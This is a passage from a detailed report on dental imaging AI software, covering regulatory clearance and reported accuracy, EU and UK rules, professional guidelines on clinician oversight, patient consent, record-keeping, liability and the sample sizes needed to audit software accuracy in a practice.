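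The 11 readers who tested DS Core Detect had much higher sensitivity with the software, and their specificity fell only from 96.2% to 94.6%. In 1,000 teeth with 50 lesions, they would find about 11 more lesions and raise about 15 more false alarms. The company also reports AUCs of 0.415 without the software and 0.639 with it, but these can't be ordinary AUCs. An ordinary AUC of 0.415 would be worse than guessing, and the readers' unaided sensitivity of 42.1% and specificity of 96.2% would give an AUC of at least 0.69.

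In Velmeni's test on scans from four US dental offices, the program numbered 98.6% of teeth correctly, but it got every tooth right in only 77.0% of scans. Its Dice score for teeth fell from 0.957 to 0.944 when the company scored missed teeth as zero. Velmeni reports no surface distances for the nerve canal, so a dentist can't tell how much of a 2 mm safety margin an error might use up.

Pearl's 82% sensitivity for dark areas at root tips doesn't account for lesions that were not visible on the radiographs, because the four dentists labelled the same images that the software read. Tests of other programs on panoramic radiographs found much lower sensitivities when CBCT was the reference.

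Pearl's main measure, wAFROC, is roughly the chance that the software rates a real lesion above the most suspicious false mark on an image without disease. For decay, the score was 0.72, just above the 0.70 minimum Pearl had set.

### The limits on use

DS Core Detect is cleared only for incidental findings in scans that a dentist ordered for another reason. Its clearance would not cover the hypothetical patient with pain in tooth 46, whose dentist ordered the scan to look for a lesion. Diagnocat's clearance would, if the patient was at least 22 and the dentist had decided independently that a CBCT scan was necessary.

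Diagnocat's users must also have at least two years' experience reading CBCT scans, whereas Dentsply Sirona's clearance requires only a dental licence. Both companies state that their software does not replace a complete review or the dentist's clinical judgement.

Diagnocat's clearance is ambiguous about when dentists should look at the program's marks. It describes the program as a "concurrent read" aid, which dentists use while reading the scan, but also limits it to "second-read" use, which normally follows the dentist's own reading.

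VELMENI 3D can export its outlines as a surface file, but the company labels this file for education and research only, "not intended for 3D printing or treatment planning". A dentist should therefore not use the file to make an implant guide, even if the software's Dice scores are high.

These limits govern what the manufacturer may promote. The FDA generally does not regulate how dentists use a cleared product, so mainly professional rules and liability law govern responsibility for use outside the limits.

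### Phone photographs and intraoral scans

DentalMonitoring, a program for following orthodontic treatment remotely, had no suitable predicate, so its manufacturer used the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a category for a new type of device with low or moderate risk. Patients photograph their teeth with a phone attached to a holder and a cheek retractor. Some measurements also need a three-dimensional model of the teeth.

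The program is for patients over the age of six. It reports only on permanent teeth, and only on surfaces visible in the photographs, so it cannot rule out decay between the teeth or on the tongue side. Patients whose connective-tissue disease prevents them from opening their mouths wide enough should not use it. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for DentalMonitoring* also bars dentists from relying on the results alone and requires further examinations, such as radiographs, for a diagnosis. It gives these results, among others:

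| Finding | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Plaque or food residue | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Gum recession | 79.9% | 97.4% |
| Tooth wear | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Poorly seated aligner | 93.2% | 86.2% |

The reference standard probably makes the software look more accurate than it is. Three orthodontists first judged the same phone pictures, and a second review then covered only the results on which they and the software disagreed. Any correction could only raise the software's measured accuracy, because nobody rechecked the cases where the software and the orthodontists agreed but might both have been wrong.

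The program measured less accurately without a three-dimensional model. In two-dimensional mode, it underestimated a 9 mm overjet (the distance by which the upper front teeth project beyond the lower ones) by 14%, or about 1.3 mm. In three-dimensional mode, it overestimated it by about 4%.

Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026) reports that 3Shape later used DentalMonitoring as the predicate for TRIOS Dx, which checks intraoral scans for decay, wear, gum recession and plaque. DentalMonitoring does not cover decay, and its photographs are a different type of input from scans, so its error rates do not show how well TRIOS Dx detects decay.

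### Updates after clearance

When a company changes its software, it first decides for itself whether the change needs a new 510(k). The FDA publishes guidance for this decision. Even when no new clearance is needed, the company must review, approve and document the change.

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise certain future changes to a program in advance. The company describes the changes and the tests that each update must pass. The 510k Database (2026), an unofficial copy of FDA data, lists such a plan for Velmeni's program for two-dimensional radiographs, which the agency cleared in September 2025. The summaries for the four programs in the first table mention no such plan.

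They also give no version numbers, so a dentist who uses a cloud service can't tell whether it is running the version that produced the published results. Even DentalMonitoring's "locked" networks, which don't keep learning from new patients, can change when the company installs a new version.

### What adverse-event reports can show

One of the FDA's arguments for lighter regulation in 2020 was that it had received no adverse-event reports in ten years about the software it was moving to class II. The only recall in that time concerned a product that a company had distributed without approval. The agency therefore rejected a proposal to require data from clinical use after clearance, although it can still order post-clearance studies under certain conditions.

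A lack of adverse event reports is weak evidence that the software is accurate. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but US law does not require dental practices to do so. If a program misses a lesion and the patient later loses the tooth, the dentist may blame the disease or their own reading. The public database also doesn't include how many scans each program has analysed, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

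The FDA has since argued that users often can't recognise errors. The imaging company Harrison.ai petitioned the agency to exempt experienced manufacturers from new 510(k) reviews for several types of software, including the class for dental detection. It claimed that radiologists would readily notice changes that affected safety. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026, replying that the true state of disease may not be known until after a misdiagnosis (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). This reasoning also weakens the FDA's earlier argument from the lack of reports, since people can't report errors they don't notice.

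### The EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software for planning implants can therefore be in a higher class than software that marks decay.

Manufacturers of devices in class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the company's quality system and reviews technical documents, but for class IIa it examines only a sample of products from each category. Transitional rules allow some older programs to stay on the market until the end of 2028, including some that entered it without such a review.

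EU law requires manufacturers to evaluate clinical evidence and keep collecting data after the product goes on sale, which is more than the US rules for image analyzers require. But the EU requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so dentists can learn less about most dental programs from EU records than from the FDA's.

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need a notified body. The manufacturer must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. That person must also remain aware of the danger of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

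These duties do not yet apply to dental software. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, including medical devices. Programs already on the market by then will come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 would remove most of the Act's direct requirements for medical devices.

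In Great Britain, device law still follows older EU directives. Much diagnostic software is in class I, so the manufacturer can declare compliance without an outside review. The regulator plans stricter classes. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

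### Clearance and patient outcomes

None of the summaries for the four X-ray programs reports whether patients kept more teeth, had fewer infections or avoided unnecessary treatment. Pearl cites the absence of adverse events in its study as a sign of safety, but the study used stored images, so it could not have harmed anyone. More broadly, the radiology society RSNA noted in comments opposing the exemption that few companies test medical AI in prospective trials and that most imaging models are trained only on past data.

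Regulators have reasons for not demanding outcome trials. The software only draws attention to part of an image, and the dentist can still examine the tooth before treating it. A trial that measured tooth loss would need many patients and several years, and by then the manufacturer might have replaced the program. FDA reviewers also find real problems without such trials. Over several years, the agency put on hold every application under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis, in each case partly because of faulty performance tests or inadequate results.

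These are good reasons not to make every company run a long trial, but they depend on dentists catching the software's mistakes. Reader studies test this only on selected images. Compulsory checks after clearance would be cheaper than outcome trials and could at least show whether a program's accuracy in dental practices matches the figures in its summary.

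## What professional guidelines require of the clinician

Regulators clear dental imaging software on the assumption that dentists will catch its mistakes, but they leave most of the details of how to do this to professional rules. Laws and the formal standards of a licensing body are binding. A licensing body's guidance on AI usually explains how existing duties apply to the new tools. Statements from professional associations are recommendations, although a court may treat them as evidence of what a careful dentist would do.

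### Reading the whole scan

The main duties for reading CBCT scans predate today's dental AI. The American Academy of Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology (AAOMR), which represents US dental radiologists, set them out in its *Executive opinion statement on performing and interpreting diagnostic cone beam computed tomography* (Carter, Farman and colleagues, 2008). The dentist who obtains the scan is responsible for interpreting it and "must examine the entire image dataset". Every scan must have an imaging report, which must go into the patient's record. The academy wants dentists who use CBCT to meet the same standards as specialist radiologists.

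Carter and colleagues write that a dentist who orders a scan to plan an implant cannot ignore the rest of the image. Dentists who are unwilling to review the whole volume may be able to get help from a dental radiologist. The recommendations use the word "must", but the academy does not intend them to "establish a legal standard of care".

Europe's dental radiologists' academy also recommended reporting on the entire dataset in its 2009 basic principles, and it based the qualifications required to report a scan on the field of view. If no dental radiologist is available, a trained dentist may report scans of the teeth and jaws up to the floor of the nose, for example with a field of 8 × 8 cm or less. Scans that extend further should go to a dental or medical radiologist. The 2008 US statement has no such limit.

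A larger field of view gives the clinician much more to interpret. A cylinder 11 cm wide and 10 cm high, the scan size in the Berlin study of incidental findings, contains about 19 times as much tissue as one 4 cm wide and 4 cm high. In their joint statement on root canal treatment, the US associations of endodontists and dental radiologists (AAE and AAOMR, 2015) recommended a field only slightly larger than the anatomy of interest, partly because a smaller field leaves less to interpret.

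AI software can't fulfil the dentist's duty to review the whole scan volume, because it checks only for the findings on its list. For the hypothetical patient with pain in tooth 46, the dentist would still have to examine the neighbouring teeth and the rest of the visible jaw, even if the software produced an unambiguous result for tooth 46.

The 2015 statement has one sentence on interpretation, which advises clinicians to refer any question about an image to a dental radiologist. This works only if the clinician notices a question, and one who trusts an AI report that lists no findings may not.

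In spring 2025, the two associations approved an update to replace that statement, and they published it in January 2026 (Sousa Melo, Fayad and colleagues, *AAE and AAOMR Joint Position Statement*). According to the AAE's summary, the update "introduces how AI may support image interpretation", which could help clinicians become more confident and consistent. It also calls for more training in interpretation for both dentists and auxiliary staff. The summary does not describe any new duties for clinicians that arise from AI.

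More confidence is not always an improvement, because readers in the Amsterdam study also felt surer of their wrong answers.

The update keeps the rule that dentists should use CBCT selectively. The American Dental Association takes the same position in its latest imaging recommendations, where every decision to take an image starts with a clinical examination (Dental Tribune's *ADA updates guidance on appropriate use of dental imaging*). Dentists therefore should not take a scan just because they have software that can analyse it.

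### Who checks the AI output

Professional bodies broadly agree that the clinician, not the software, is responsible for a diagnosis. They differ in how much checking they ask for.

The FDI World Dental Federation, which represents national dental associations, prepared an AI policy for its general assembly in September 2024. The policy recommends that dentists use AI programs as "assistance systems" and "safeguard themselves against automation bias", but doesn't explain how. FDI's *Digital Dentistry* (2025) adds only general advice to retain professional judgement. The US Academy of General Dentistry adopted a similarly broad position in 2023, that AI "should never supersede or replace the dental practitioner in clinical decisions".

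The Australian Dental Association's policy, last amended in November 2023, is more specific. Under it, only a dental practitioner should decide to act on an AI result, and only after considering the patient's history, examination and relevant tests. An AI mark on a bitewing would therefore not be enough by itself to justify drilling. The association also wants each practice that uses AI for patient care to have "accountable independent governance" that monitors the system's performance. It's hard to see who could do this independently in a practice with one dentist.

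The Australian policy limits generative AI, which writes text or creates images, to low-risk tasks such as drafting notes and reports that a practitioner or staff member will verify. Whether drafting a CBCT report counts as low-risk is debatable. In a Chinese study, incorrect statements became more common in some specialties when radiologists edited AI-written CBCT reports.

The Royal College of Dental Surgeons of Ontario, which licenses dentists in the Canadian province, went furthest in its draft guidance, telling them to "critically review and evaluate all AI-generated outputs" for accuracy, completeness and bias. The college stated that the guidance created no new requirements, but dentists are still bound by the underlying duties, such as providing competent care and protecting health information.

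Insurance Portal's *Artificial intelligence in dentistry guidance underlines need for transparency* reports that the college later approved a final version, which stresses that AI does not allow dentists to provide care beyond their existing knowledge, skills or judgement. A dentist who can't read a CBCT volume therefore can't rely on software to read it for them. Alberta's regulator confirmed in the same article that it had not yet published formal guidelines.

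Ontario's regulator, the RCDSO, also provides a checklist, *Assessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools*, for dentists who are considering a product. If the answer to any question is "No", the dentist should not use the tool until satisfied that it is safe and effective. One question is whether the tool performs consistently across diverse populations. Diagnocat's Canadian manual gives no results by age, sex or region, so a dentist couldn't answer "Yes" from the manual alone.

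UK dentists have less guidance on AI. Their regulator, the General Dental Council (GDC), commissioned a review of AI in dental services that covered 45 studies from 12 countries, but none from the UK (GDC, 2025). The GDC's *Other guidance for dental professionals* lists documents on subjects such as remote consultations and tooth whitening, but none on AI. The GDC has joined other regulators in promising "high-level principles" for AI in healthcare, according to *Dental regulation, standards and fitness to practise*. In October 2026 it publicised research on dental students' use of AI (Nolan, 2026).

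In *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in dental practice*, the British Dental Association tells dentists that accountability for inaccurate advice "rests with you as the dental professional", not with the AI provider. However, this passage is mainly about advice on running a practice, such as staffing and contracts, and not about reading X-rays.

### Human-in-Command and the 1,000 images

In January 2026, the American Association of Orthodontists (AAO) published a position paper, *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Orthodontic Clinical Practice*. The AAO describes the paper as "not regulatory in nature", but also presents it to lawmakers and regulators, hoping to influence binding rules.

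The paper centers on the "Human-in-Command", the licensed orthodontist of record, who keeps ultimate authority and accountability for the patient's care. Before any scan, the orthodontist has to check that a tool's training data represent the practice's own patients. The orthodontist also has to decline or stop using tools whose makers don't disclose enough. Heather Stone Hopkins, who led the task force behind the paper, told Orthodontic Products that the role includes first deciding whether to rely on the system at all in a given situation, not just clicking "approve" or "override".

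Hopkins distinguishes supportive AI, whose output the clinician can fully review and change, from directive AI, which screens many cases without human review and points the clinician to a few. In her example, patients send 1,000 images for remote monitoring. A directive tool with FDA clearance might flag ten for human review, because its maker has validated that it can safely screen out the other 990. With a supportive tool, a human must review all 1,000 images before they influence care.

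This conflicts with the claim that a clinician must review every AI output. The 990 results of "no action needed" are also outputs, so an orthodontist who followed Ontario's draft literally would have to check them all. In *The Unified Voice for Orthodontists*, the AAO instead insists that a licensed professional be responsible for "every clinical decision affecting a patient's health". An orthodontist can be responsible for a screening system without looking at each image, but then makes the main decision when adopting the system, before seeing the patients' photographs.

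Hopkins' example uses optimistic numbers for the kind of tool she describes. In the FDA's summary, DentalMonitoring detected poorly seated aligners with a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 86.2%. If 50 of 1,000 images showed a poorly seated aligner, the program would flag about 47 of them and about 131 of the other 950. The orthodontist would review 178 images rather than the ten in Hopkins' example, and about three poorly seated aligners would be among the 822 images no human would see.

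Three misses may be acceptable if the patients send new photographs a week later and a poor fit does little harm in the meantime. A missed tumour on a CBCT scan would be far more serious, and the patient might not have another scan for years.

FDA clearance alone also doesn't permit a dentist to skip the cases a tool leaves unflagged, since cleared programs such as Diagnocat do not replace a complete review. Whether a dentist can skip them depends on the use for which the tool was validated and cleared. The AAO's paper likewise bases oversight on what a tool does and how much it influences care. Hopkins' example is therefore reasonable for some remote monitoring, but not for reading dental X-rays.

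An orthodontist who relies on screening could check a random sample of the unflagged images. If 100 of the 990 were checked and none had problems, up to about 3% of the 990, or nearly 30 images, could still have problems that the screening missed.

### Telling patients and obtaining consent

Most of these organisations want patients to know when AI affects their care, but not all of them require consent.

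| Organisation | Force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario's dental regulator | Guidance on existing duties | Tell patients before AI directly affects their care; accommodate those who want little or no AI, where possible |
| Ontario's dental hygiene regulator | Guidance on existing duties | Explain the AI tools, obtain consent and offer alternatives to those who refuse |
| New Zealand's Dental Council | Regulator's guidance | Explain what AI will be used for and get consent before using it in care |
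| American Association of Orthodontists | Recommendation | Tell patients about the AI and whether their de-identified data will train it |
| Australian Dental Association | Recommendation | Make sure patients understand how much AI contributes and what its limits are |
| Dental Protection (UK) | Advice to members | Obtain consent before using tools that share personal data with a third party |

The hygienists' entry comes from CDHO's *Artificial Intelligence in Dental Hygiene Practice* (2026), and the New Zealand entry from the Dental Council's *Use of AI in Oral healthcare* (2025). The orthodontists' entry follows *Orthodontists have to stay in charge of AI*, published by Becker's Dental. Dental Protection helps its members with legal claims and complaints, and its adviser Raj Rattan explains its position in *Top 10 frequently asked questions on AI in dentistry* (2026).

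A dentist can easily respect a patient's refusal of automated analysis when the software only gives a second opinion, because the dentist can read the scan without it. This is harder when planning aligners, because separating the teeth in the scan by hand is slow, and a practice that sends its scans to an aligner company may have no say in how the company processes them.

Agreeing to AI in one's own care is different from agreeing to let a company train its software on one's data. Ontario's draft guidance calls for express consent to such training. Rattan notes that UK data protection guidance requires patients to be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Withdrawal can stop future use of a scan, but deleting the scan doesn't remove what a network has already learned from it.

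CDHO also bars hygienists from entering identifiable client information into public tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. CBCT files usually contain the patient's name and date of birth, so uploading one to a chatbot without removing these details would break the rule.

Rattan advises clinicians to explain the risk of false positives and false negatives, because patients can't give valid consent unless they understand how the technology influences their care. A patient could understand that program B from the earlier example misses 19 of 50 lesions and that, at 5% prevalence, about six in ten of its flags are wrong. But for many products, the dentist has no such figures for the patient's type of tooth.

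### What to write in the record

Dental Protection's checklist for members gives the most detailed advice on records. The dentist should record the name and version of the AI system, how and when it was used, and what it was for. The dentist should also compare the output with the patient's signs, history and test results, then record the reasons for the final decision. Dental Protection's *Embracing AI* adds that the record should show how far the output agreed with the clinical assessment.

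For tooth 46, such an entry might record that the dentist saw a 2 mm dark area at the root tip, then consulted the software, which flagged no lesion. It would also include the results of tapping the tooth and testing the gum around it, and the dentist's reasons for diagnosing an infection despite the software's result.

The checklist does not include the operating threshold, although the software would have flagged tooth 46 at a lower one. Without the threshold, a later reader of the record can't tell whether the software found nothing suspicious or scored the lesion just below the threshold.

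The version of a cloud service can be difficult to record, so saving the original output with the date is sensible. It also preserves evidence if a later version gives a different result for the same scan.

Recording the reasons for rejecting AI findings takes time. At 1.4 false flags per patient, the rate in the earlier example, a dentist who scans ten patients a week would have to explain about 14 rejected flags a week for a single type of finding. Writing only "AI finding reviewed" each time would be quicker, but it would not show why the dentist disagreed.

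### Delegation to staff

A dentist can delegate taking a CBCT scan more easily than interpreting it. Carter and colleagues allow trained operators to position the patient and make the exposure, but advise dentists to check local law first. Some places treat a CBCT scanner as a medical device, and an assistant certified for ordinary dental radiographs may not be qualified to use it there. The practitioner who obtains the images remains responsible for interpreting them.

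AI makes this division less clear, because an assistant can now open a report with coloured findings before the dentist has seen the scan. Hopkins advises practices to check which duties their state allows staff to perform, and to decide in advance who reviews an AI result, who passes it on and who acts on it (Orthodontic Products). Ontario's draft guidance also tells dentists to train staff in a tool's uses, limits and risks.

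An assistant could check that the report belongs to the right patient and that every visible tooth has an entry. It is riskier for the assistant to dismiss a flag, because doing so involves a judgement about disease and the dentist may never learn of the flag. Showing patients the coloured marks before the dentist has checked them is also risky.

Hygienists have their own professional duties. The CDHO expects them to analyse AI output critically and to monitor whether a tool disadvantages particular groups of patients. A practice therefore needs its hygienists, as well as its dentists, to learn how the software works.

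### Liability

Dentists who use AI probably remain legally responsible for their diagnoses and treatment. Rattan advises UK dentists that they can't transfer their duty of care to an algorithm under current law, even if they can't see how it reached its answer. This advice is an indemnifier's interpretation of general legal principles, and courts have not yet defined how a competent dentist should use AI.

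Members of Dental Protection can ask for help with problems involving AI only if the system is not fully autonomous and a human oversees it and makes the final decision. It's unclear whether this would cover an orthodontist for the 990 images that nobody reviewed. The orthodontist chose the system and could have looked at any image, but made no decision about the one that the software wrongly passed.

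A dentist can be at fault for following a wrong flag from the software or for ignoring a correct one. Saved output makes it easier to prove that a dentist ignored a correct flag, since a patient's lawyer can point to the coloured box around the lesion. But if a program raises many false alarms, a careful dentist will reject most of its flags. A short note of the dentist's reasons, written at the time, is therefore better evidence of care than a record of always agreeing with the software.

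Manufacturers may share liability if a defect in their software contributes to a patient's injury. The Australian Dental Association wants them to accept "a level of responsibility" for the information their products provide, but its policy doesn't bind them. New EU product liability rules cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and make it easier for injured patients to claim compensation from the manufacturer.

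The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for US states, has considered a proposal to let certain AI systems deliver clinical services independently, with their own licences and payment rules. The council did not advance it after orthodontists and other dental groups objected, but the AAO expects the council to return to the subject at its December 2026 meeting. Such a law would undermine the assumption in all the guidelines above that a licensed person is responsible for each decision.

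### Monitoring accuracy in one practice

Ontario's regulator and the Australian Dental Association both want dentists to monitor how well their software performs, and Dental Protection advises members to log and audit its use. None of them explains how many cases this takes. For sensitivity, a simple estimate is

n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

Here n is the number of affected teeth, Se is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval. With an expected sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62. If 5% of teeth have a lesion, finding 62 affected teeth means examining about 1,240.

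| Aim of the audit | Affected teeth | Teeth to examine at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points | 62 | 1,240 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | 246 | 4,920 |
| Detect a fall from 80% to 70% after an update | 294 before and 294 after | 5,880 before and 5,880 after |

The last row is for a practice that compares different patients before and after the update and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. At two small CBCT scans a week, with six teeth in each, the first audit would take about two years and the last more than 18, by which time the manufacturer would probably have changed the software several times.

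These figures are also too low if affected teeth cluster in the same patients. With two affected teeth per patient and a correlation of 0.1, the first audit would need about 68 affected teeth and 1,360 teeth in total.

The auditor has to examine every tooth, including those the software didn't flag. Checking only the flagged teeth gives the positive predictive value but doesn't show how many lesions the software missed. The auditor should also read the scans without seeing the AI output, because automation bias could make the software look better than it is. Even then, the audit only measures agreement with the auditor. A practice can't justify extra CBCT scans just to check how well software reads its ordinary radiographs, so it would have to use scans that patients needed anyway.

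Limiting the task to root-filled teeth makes it smaller. At the pooled prevalence of 39%, about 159 such teeth would include 62 with a lesion. The result would apply only to these teeth, but they are among those for which dentists most need reliable software.

Several practices could also pool their cases. Ten practices would need to contribute only 124 teeth each for the first audit. But the pooled figure would be an average, so it could hide poor results from one practice's scanner.

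A practice can check software updates more easily by analysing the same stored scans again. For example, it could keep 100 scans with agreed diagnoses and run them through each new version. The dentist can then see which findings changed and look at those scans to judge which version was right. If no findings change in any of the 100 scans, the share of similar scans that would change is probably below about 3%. The practice needs patients' permission where the law requires it, and the manufacturer has to let customers resubmit old scans.

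Staff can detect some failures without statistics. For example, they can spot an overlooked tooth, like those in the Karlsruhe study, by comparing the report with the patient's chart. Practices can also record the lesions that dentists found and the software missed, then report them to the manufacturer. These records can reveal patterns, such as repeated misses beside crowns, but can't be used to calculate the software's sensitivity because they omit lesions that both the dentist and the software missed.

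### What dentists have to decide for themselves

The Ontario draft, the Australian and FDI policies and Dental Protection's checklist do not state whether the dentist should read the image before seeing the AI output. Dental Protection asks for a comparison before the final diagnosis, but a dentist could do this after looking at either the image or the AI output first, and the order can affect the reading.

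None of these documents sets a minimum time for reviewing a scan. The 2008 radiologists' statement requires a systematic review of all the image data but doesn't specify how to record it. A dentist could scroll through hundreds of slices in a few seconds and claim to have examined them all. Practices that buy AI to save time have a reason to shorten the part of the review that the software doesn't cover.

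The documents also do not specify an acceptable error rate. The Australian policy calls for results that match or exceed the accepted standard of care but gives no figure for that standard. One item on Ontario's checklist is proof of "improved efficiency or accuracy", so a tool that made dentists faster but no more accurate could satisfy it.

Without such figures, dentists must weigh missed disease against false alarms themselves. At 5% prevalence, switching DS Core Detect from its standard to its high-sensitivity setting would find about six more lesions per 1,000 teeth and add about 38 false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the dentist responds to each flag. If the dentist only takes a second look at the same scan, the false alarms add a few minutes of work, but if some lead to unnecessary root canal treatment, they harm patients.
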